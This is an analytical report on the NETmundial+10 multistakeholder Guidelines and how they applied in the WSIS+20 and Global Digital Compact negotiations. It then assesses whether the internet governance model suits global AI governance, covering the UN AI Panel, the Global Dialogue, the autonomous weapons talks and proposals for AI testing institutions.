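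The wording on the IGF changed significantly in those days. UN DESA's *WSIS+20 Rev3* (2025) suggested that the IGF consider a segment for "dialogue between governments and other stakeholder groups", while the final resolution asks it to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". This puts governments at the centre of an event that Kleinwächter values for treating all groups equally, and the other groups could not comment on the change. He sees it as a tolerable compromise, because some governments had wanted a separate track with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. Another late change helped the IGF, which governments now call "the primary" multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance instead of "a unique and global" one.

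Non-state actors intervened in the last stage, though not through the board. After the third revision, the US government indicated that it would probably call for a vote, which would have broken the WSIS tradition of consensus. A group of leading American technology companies then wrote to the State Department in support of the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. The US spoke last in the closing debate and did not ask for a vote. Kleinwächter writes in *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*, his quarterly report for the German domain registry DENIC, that the letter "clearly had the desired effect", but he shows only that the decision came after the letter. If he is right, the most effective outside intervention was private lobbying by large companies, and the Guidelines' warning about unequal power applies to the process that saved the consensus.

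### What it means to take note

In paragraph 94 of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments "take note of the NETmundial+10 guidelines for multi-stakeholder collaboration and consensus-building". They date the Guidelines' endorsement to April 2024, without mentioning who endorsed them, and describe the Guidelines as "a contribution to strengthening Internet governance through inclusive participation, balanced representation and openness". The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 17 December 2025, according to the UN's record, though Kleinwächter's report for DENIC on early 2026 gives 20 December.

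In its September 2001 decision *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"*, the UN General Assembly reiterated that these are "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The rest of paragraph 94 is more favourable, presenting the Guidelines as a contribution to something governments want. But in it governments do not promise to use the Guidelines or ask any UN body to do so. The paragraph also mentions only internet governance, whereas the São Paulo statement was meant for digital policy as a whole.

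Delegates pay attention to these verbs. The third revision had "welcomed" the establishment of the AI Panel and "reaffirmed" the GDC's approach to AI, but in the final text governments only "note" both. The paragraph on the Guidelines, by contrast, said "take note" from its first appearance in the United Nations' *Rev1* (2025), the November revision, and its wording did not change afterwards. Someone evidently persuaded the co-facilitators to add the paragraph after the August draft, which was a modest success. The fact that it stayed in the text is weaker evidence of support, because governments had little reason to object to a neutral sentence with no obligations.

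All 193 member states took note of the Guidelines in a UN resolution, which Kleinwächter calls a small but important step towards sharing policy development and decision-making. Afnic, the French domain registry, also sees the reference as part of a solid foundation for better collaboration. Citing it may help supporters in later negotiations, but it doesn't prove that governments accept shared decision-making.

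### The two procedures against the process steps

The comparison below applies four of the Guidelines' twelve process steps to the two negotiations. Kleinwächter proposes using the Guidelines as a yardstick, but this comparison and its judgements are original to this report.

| Process step | GDC, 2023–2024 | WSIS+20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Publish clear information and accessible records | Partly met. The UN published drafts, but the G77 and China response reached stakeholders as a leak. | Partly met. The co-facilitators published the early drafts, but the final talks took place behind closed doors. |
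| 7. Draft from dialogue and consult the wider community | Partly met. Stakeholders commented in writing and in two-minute statements. | Largely met until the final talks, with several rounds of consultation. |
| 8. Revise the draft and report how and why | Half met. Governments revised the draft, but no procedure governed the use of input in the final negotiations. | Half met. A marked-up text showed the changes but not the reasons. |
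| 9. Involve all stakeholders in weighing trade-offs and reaching agreement | Not met. Governments negotiated and decided. | Not met. The Sounding Board could not even observe. |

WSIS+20 followed the Guidelines somewhat more closely, mainly because stakeholders could comment on successive drafts. In both cases, governments came closest to meeting the steps that let stakeholders comment, but failed to meet the one that would have let stakeholders share in the decision. WSIS+20 did no better on Step 10, which gives the wider community a chance to react to the final outcome, because the compromise appeared one day before its adoption.

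Some governments also felt excluded, and delegations complained of a lack of transparency and a rushed final stage, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, a summary of the closing debate. Step 9 may be too much to expect of a negotiation in which only states can adopt the result. But WSIS+20 also fell short of the São Paulo statement's milder request that governments document how they used contributions, since a marked-up draft does not explain the choices behind it.

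### His verdict and the 2027 review

Kleinwächter called the outcome "a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape" but did not consider it a breakthrough. He wrote that it was the lowest level at which adversaries could agree, and that its weakness was probably its strength. The US rejected references to gender, climate and the UN's development goals, while the G77 and China found the whole package too weak, but nobody blocked it. Governments reaffirmed the Tunis definition of internet governance and made the IGF permanent.

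He also counts 51 uses of "multistakeholder" and "stakeholders" in the new document, compared with 22 in the Tunis Agenda and 19 in the 2015 review. This is poor evidence that the multistakeholder approach has grown stronger, since the governments that approved the wording had excluded stakeholders from the room. Kleinwächter himself writes in the same article that many governments pay only lip service to the model.

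Others read the result differently. Tech Policy Press's *Twenty years on what WSIS+20 means for international digital governance* says it can be read as a "defensive success" because it largely preserved the existing approach against pressure for change. It also reports that the US has since withdrawn from 66 international organisations and bodies, including the UN department that administers the IGF. Kleinwächter counts the IGF's permanence as the review's most important result, but the title of the Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20 the UN swallows the IGF* (2025) suggests a worry that the UN is absorbing the forum.

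In early 2026, Kleinwächter turned to the GDC review in *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*, another article for CircleID. He argued that preparations had to start that year, in close cooperation with the follow-up to WSIS and the UN's development goals. In his view, governments had taken note of the Guidelines and it was now time to move "from talking the talk to walking the walk". He suggested repeating the Sounding Board and using the Guidelines for the next steps.

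At the IGF in June 2025, in the session covered by Digital Watch's *Open Forum #48 Implementation of the Global Digital Compact* (2025), he had already argued for joining the GDC and WSIS+20 processes and warned against carrying out the GDC in isolation. He also supported a Swiss proposal for a multistakeholder advisory group to UNGIS, the network that coordinates UN agencies on digital matters. Eugenio Garcia of the Brazilian government thought a joint road map might be ideal. He said the GDC "train" had already left the station, but believed there was still time to align the two processes.

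Both ideas have made progress. The proposal for an advisory group failed to win a majority during WSIS+20, but UNGIS decided on 14 May 2026 to create a Multistakeholder Consultation Group of 15 to 20 members, as Kleinwächter reports in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026). The group will meet three times a year online and once in person. UNGIS had also presented a joint road map for WSIS and the GDC in April. Switzerland has gone further and proposed that the bodies in this wider system base their working methods on the Guidelines, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026).

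At EuroDIG in May 2026, Kleinwächter proposed that the IGF's advisory group and the AI Panel each appoint a liaison to the other. Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Review Outcomes and the Path to Implementation* (2026) records the discussion. A British official said the WSIS+20 outcome should count on two coming occasions, one of them the GDC review. Ana Neves of the Portuguese government complained that the growing number of processes caused "a lot of confusion among governments". EuroDIG adopted the liaison proposal in its messages, but the IGF's advisory group left it for later discussion.

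These arrangements give stakeholders more ways to contribute to the UN system, but they do not yet resolve Kleinwächter's original complaint about the GDC. In the WSIS+20 resolution, governments say that the 2027 review "will draw on inputs from all relevant stakeholders", the IGF and several UN bodies. They do not say who will assess those inputs, or whether anyone will explain how negotiators used them. The Assembly could still include such rules in the procedure for the review. It settled the procedure for WSIS+20 nine months before the closing meeting.

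### Whether procedure still matters

In CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026), Joanna Kulesza, a law professor who directs the Lodz Cyber Hub, argues that the important decisions are moving elsewhere as governments increasingly exercise power over the internet through security policy, criminal law and alliances. The IGF and ICANN continue to work and retain their legitimacy, but they have less influence over outcomes, and the IGF's new permanent status has not given it authority.

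One of her main examples is the UN cybercrime convention, whose rules on jurisdiction and access to data directly affect internet companies, registries and infrastructure operators. Another is NATO, which recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations in 2016 and now treats undersea cables, cloud services and satellites as matters of collective defence. As a result, governments judge suppliers partly by their political alignment. Even a well-run open procedure at the IGF has little effect on these choices.

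Kulesza advises non-state groups to offer practical guidance on matters such as domain name abuse and safeguards for lawful access to data, to engage with security officials, and to get involved early when states begin to apply new treaties. She warns that "reliance on process alone" risks making these groups less relevant, which is a serious problem for the Guidelines because they deal only with process.

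Kleinwächter quotes her in his outlook for 2026 and accepts much of her diagnosis. He considers it nearly unavoidable that governments will play a bigger role in internet governance, and equally unavoidable that companies, civil society and technical experts will play a bigger role in making public policy for it. He thinks the only way forward is a better understanding of each group's role and new models of "shared decision making", which he says governments agreed to in the Tunis Agenda.

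The Tunis definition helps him less than this suggests, because it covers shared decision-making procedures but not shared decisions. Governments can accept a common procedure that leaves the decision to them, as they did at WSIS+20. Kleinwächter also does not explain why a government that can act through criminal law or a military alliance would choose to share power.

His article contains some evidence that security policy is not wholly closed. After an international commission recommended a multistakeholder approach to military AI, a UN resolution of December 2025 provided for three days of informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva, open to all stakeholders. The exchanges let outsiders speak, but they are not negotiations. Kulesza's advice and the Guidelines could be combined in such settings, with non-state groups bringing the technical guidance she recommends and governments reporting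 what they did with it. However, the Guidelines cannot get those groups into meetings that governments have decided to close.

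## Whether the model fits AI governance

On 23 April 2026, Kleinwächter sent a written statement to the UN's stakeholder consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He published it on CircleID in May as part of *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, along with his view of the politics around the new UN bodies. In it he argues that the Tunis definition of internet governance also suits AI, and proposes a link between the AI Panel and the IGF.

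### An old definition for a new subject

Kleinwächter writes that people disagree on what "AI governance" means and confuse each other by using it in different senses. Internet governance had the same problem before the Tunis definition, and he thinks all three elements of that definition carry over. AI governance has to be multistakeholder because no group can manage the future of AI alone, and if one group dictated the terms, the result could be "subordination, exploitation and political tyranny". It should follow a philosophy of sharing, which for him includes open source, open data, transparency and bottom-up policy-making. It should also be holistic, covering legal, economic, cultural and ethical questions as well as technical ones.

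Kleinwächter changes the second element when he applies it to AI. In Tunis, governments spoke of shared principles, rules and procedures, and his version adds sharing the technology. A government could accept common rules for AI and still want the most dangerous systems kept closed. Later in the same statement he stresses the high risks of AI, but he does not discuss whether they count against openness.

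NETmundial+10 plays only a small part in this argument. Kleinwächter complains that every new digital problem has produced its own "governance", from cyber governance to data governance, and he cites NETmundial+10 for its broader terms, "digital policy processes" and "governance of the digital world". He does not mention the Guidelines. In his spring 2026 report for DENIC, he describes people from the internet community who apply the 2014 NETmundial principles to AI. Their reasoning closely resembles his own, but he does not mention the Guidelines there either. Elsewhere he recommends them for digital policy in general, and since AI is part of digital policy, it is reasonable to infer that he would want them used for AI too.

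Kleinwächter leaves the AI Panel to propose a full definition of AI governance. This is a curious choice, because the Tunis definition came from a multistakeholder working group with a mandate to define its subject, while the AI Panel is a group of experts whose task is to assess scientific evidence. A scientific panel has no special authority to answer the political question of who should take part in governing AI.

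### Higher risk and machine autonomy

Kleinwächter concedes two main differences between AI and the internet. The first is risk. Twenty-five years ago people saw the internet mostly as an opportunity, and its risks concerned the technical security of networks. He considers the risks of AI higher and partly political. He cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who compared AI to a knife that can make other knives beyond human control, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compared AI regulation to the rules that require cars to have brakes and steering wheels. Kleinwächter concludes that AI governance "needs rules, much more than Internet Governance", whose daily operation could safely be left to engineers. He doesn't use the word "binding", but he speaks of regulation, and the car rules in Hinton's comparison are law.

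The second difference is autonomy. An institution was always in charge of the internet's servers and registries, even where some procedures ran automatically, but an AI system can make the decision itself. Kleinwächter's example is a weapon that recognises a person's face and decides to kill them. He insists on a human in the loop for such decisions.

These concessions weaken the case for using the 2014 principles as a model. The principles are voluntary and depend on naming and shaming, which is not why carmakers fit brakes. Experience with voluntary AI rules is also discouraging. The G7's Hiroshima process has a code of conduct for AI developers and a reporting system managed by the OECD, the kind of monitoring NETmundial lacked. Yet a Brookings Institution analysis, which Kleinwächter summarises for DENIC, found that some relevant developers still feel no obligation to report.

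The Guidelines fit AI governance better because they concern how people make rules, and a parliament could follow most of them while drafting a binding AI law. Applying them to international law is harder because only governments can adopt a treaty, and they may close the final talks to everyone else, as they did at WSIS+20.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Diplomacy on Kleinwächter's example, the killing machine, has stalled. In *Learning from History* (CircleID, 2025), he warned that Ukraine and Gaza had become testbeds for autonomous weapons and that the risk of fighting beyond human control was growing. Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they decide by consensus.

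An expert group finished three years of work there on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group's final report was heavily watered down, although a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers at the review conference that followed in November.

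Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, on the last morning, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

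Rough consensus would have let the majority go ahead without Russia, as it did in São Paulo in 2014, but the text adopted there was not binding. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia could still restrain the states that joined it and might influence others. Kleinwächter's principle requires a human in the loop, however, and such a treaty would not put one in the loop of Russian weapons.

The Guidelines offer little help with this problem because their item on resolving conflicts assumes that the participants want a decision. In Geneva, a government that preferred no rules could block them by withholding consent.

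### The AI Panel and the proposal for liaisons

The UN chose the AI Panel's members from more than 2,600 applicants and appointed them in February 2026. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Every year the panel assesses the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.

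The panel's 50-page first report covers seven areas, from AI research to human rights and governance. Kleinwächter's summer report for DENIC highlights a dilemma the panel describes, in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but the evidence lags behind AI development and may arrive too late. Consultation makes this worse, because AI keeps developing during every round of comments that the Guidelines require. Governments could adopt provisional rules and revise them later, which would fit the Guidelines' last step, on monitoring and adapting a process.

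Kleinwächter has a modest plan for the AI Panel and the IGF's advisory group to exchange liaisons. He fears that separate communities will form around internet and AI governance and duplicate each other's work. The two bodies have few connections now. He writes for DENIC that the AI Panel's only internet expert is Ressa, a former co-chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel. Meanwhile, the IGF has had a policy network on AI for several years, and he estimates that nearly half the sessions at its 2025 meeting dealt with AI.

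The EuroDIG messages that adopted the idea in May 2026 present the liaisons, which would have no vote, as a way "to resolve confusion about AI governance". The messages mistakenly attribute the AI Panel to WSIS+20 instead of the GDC. According to DENIC, an IGF working group had earlier suggested similar links with UN negotiations on cybersecurity and with the World Trade Organization.

Liaisons would cost almost nothing and could save the panel from repeating work the IGF has already done. But they would pass information between two bodies that cannot make rules, so they would not give companies or civil society a larger part in decisions about AI.

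### The first Global Dialogue

Interest in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance was high before it began. Kleinwächter reports 368 requests to speak in the first round of online consultations and more than 1,500 written contributions. At two minutes each, 368 speakers would need over twelve hours.

The meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, including representatives of companies and civil society, academics and technical experts. The UN thus brought together many of the governments that were missing from NETmundial+10. The US government rejected the Dialogue.

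Civil society also had a place in the governmental part of the programme, where Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) gave a keynote (APC, 2026). He said that AI governance has no "truly blank slate" and should learn from WSIS and the IGF. He also said he was uneasy about the pressure to leap ahead to AI while people were still trying to get digital governance right. His argument is close to Kleinwächter's, but he was more doubtful about how well the earlier work had gone.

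The participants discussed testing, risks, standards and child protection. A central demand was that humans continue to make the final decision in critical areas such as policing, healthcare and military AI, which matches Kleinwächter's point about autonomy. They also called for a "dialogue of dialogues" to connect the many forums on AI.

According to an EJIL: Talk! article, the statements by the G77 and China, Japan, and Türkiye did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The statements were short, so these omissions do not necessarily signal opposition, and Japan is unlikely to oppose human rights. But the NETmundial principles begin with human rights, so applying them to AI could meet resistance from the first principle. The article considers universal access to AI technology the theme most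 likely to lead to commitments.

Measured against the Guidelines, the Dialogue did well on openness. The UN invited many contributions and posted delegations' statements online. Many people wanted to be heard, but the number of speakers and submissions doesn't show whether anyone's input changed the programme or the discussion. Following the Guidelines would mean explaining how the organisers used more than 1,500 submissions. That is a lot of work, but they could group similar proposals and answer each group before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

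The comparison is also a little unfair, because several of the process steps concern drafting and revising a text, while the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. In that respect it is more like the IGF than NETmundial.

The Guidelines are easier to apply to the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU announced four days before the Dialogue. Its members include presidents, heads of international organisations and executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. The commission intends to promote a multistakeholder approach, but Kleinwächter, writing for DENIC, points out that it has no civil society members. Anyone can compare its membership list with the Guidelines' step on identifying all relevant groups.

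### The American refusal

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI adoption could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". Earlier that month, the US had voted against appointing the AI Panel's members.

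This position deserves serious consideration because UN diplomacy is slow, as the weapons talks show, and AI changes quickly. A government can repeal a bad national law sooner than nearly 200 governments can amend a treaty. Global rules would also give a say over AI to states that censor their citizens and would like to control what AI systems tell them.

Kleinwächter agrees with part of Washington's position. He doesn't want governments alone to control AI, and he expects companies to share in its governance. Unlike Washington, he considers regulation necessary. Some people in the American industry also want international action. He reports for DENIC that in July, 1,384 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI work. He also sees more nuanced views emerging in the US, citing a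 June executive order on advanced AI. Abroad, however, the US has proposed barring the ITU from supporting work on AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to a summary in CircleID's *Internet Governance*.

On 16 July, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative that had 38 members by the end of August. The treaty gives non-state groups no role. Its signatories include Brazil, which hosted both São Paulo meetings, and Kenya, which helped lead the WSIS+20 negotiations and is hosting the IGF in December. Both may have joined for help with AI infrastructure and still support the multistakeholder approach elsewhere. But their signatures show that even governments friendly to that approach don't regard it as a condition for cooperating on AI.

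Who is right in the dispute with Washington depends partly on facts that will become clearer. The American case strengthens if national laws and company safeguards contain harms that cross borders. It weakens if serious incidents spread from countries with lax rules, or if American companies end up following rules that other governments wrote without them.

### A new institution or a network

In September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a call for stronger controls on the most advanced AI models. More than 30 countries signed, most of them European. They want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. They also propose exploring a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

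The best argument for such an institution is that it could verify compliance. A government that restrains its own companies needs to know that others are doing the same, and it has little reason to trust their word. Someone also has to convene governments in an emergency, when there is no time to argue over who should host the meeting. Kleinwächter's demand for rules puts him close to the signatories on testing and standards. But in his statement he also says there are already too many separate forums and wants to connect them, which is a reason for caution about the institution. Much would depend on whether the institution let other groups take part in its work or excluded them, as the Shanghai treaty does.

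Konstantinos Komaitis supports the signatories' testing demands but doubts the need for a central body. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), he points out that no single organisation runs the internet, and that separate bodies manage its standards, addresses and names.

His best example is security. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, a coordination centre opened in the US, but it did not become a world authority. Response teams multiplied in different countries and sectors, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST helped them exchange information. Komaitis wants the new AI safety institutes to develop the same way. An evaluator in Nairobi may notice risks involving language or public services that one in Silicon Valley misses, and common methods would make their results comparable.

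Komaitis's proposal is closer than any other to Kleinwächter's distributed, bottom-up ideal. But Komaitis gives each group a different job, so that no one actor controls the knowledge needed to govern AI. He says the aim is not "to give every actor an equal seat at the table". Kleinwächter has long defended equal footing, but Komaitis's version may suit AI better, because an equal seat is of little use to people who cannot examine the systems under discussion.

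The network of institutes also has a weakness. Response teams shared information because a flaw in one computer network threatened all the others, but an AI company may have more to lose than to gain from letting outsiders find faults in its model. Komaitis wants governments to set rules and companies to provide access. If a company refuses, some government has to compel it, and few governments have the leading companies within their jurisdiction. The network's success therefore depends on whether the institutes get enough access to find dangerous faults before release, and whether governments act on what they find. If both happen, a central institution would add little beyond a place to meet.

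### Whether the comparison holds

Kleinwächter's spring report for DENIC describes a group of people, mainly from business, computer science and mathematics, who think the internet is the wrong place to look for lessons. They regard AI as a new phenomenon that needs new principles. They argue that the internet has critical resources, domain names and IP addresses, that somebody must coordinate, while AI depends on data and algorithms, which elude global coordination. An article summarised in CircleID's *Featured Blogs* raises the related possibility that AI needs separate rules for each sector instead of a global architecture.

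Kleinwächter answers that without the internet there would be no AI, and that governance should build on what exists. The first point proves little, since the internet depends on electricity but is not governed like a power grid. The second is stronger, because openness, accountability and a duty to explain decisions are useful in making rules for almost anything, whether or not AI resembles the internet. He also accepts that there are probably other differences besides those he lists.

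The objection is stronger against his hope that voluntary cooperation will work. Internet operators follow common standards because a network that ignores them cannot connect to the others, but an AI model works even if its developer ignores every agreed principle. The need to connect secured much of the compliance that other fields secure through law, and AI governance would have to create a substitute incentive. Gabriel Accascina, in a proposal also summarised by CircleID, suggests a UN-led system of independent model testing, based on the World Health Organization's approval of medicines for procurement, with government purchasing as the incentive. If developers had to pass a test to win public contracts, they would have a commercial reason to help write the standards and then follow them.
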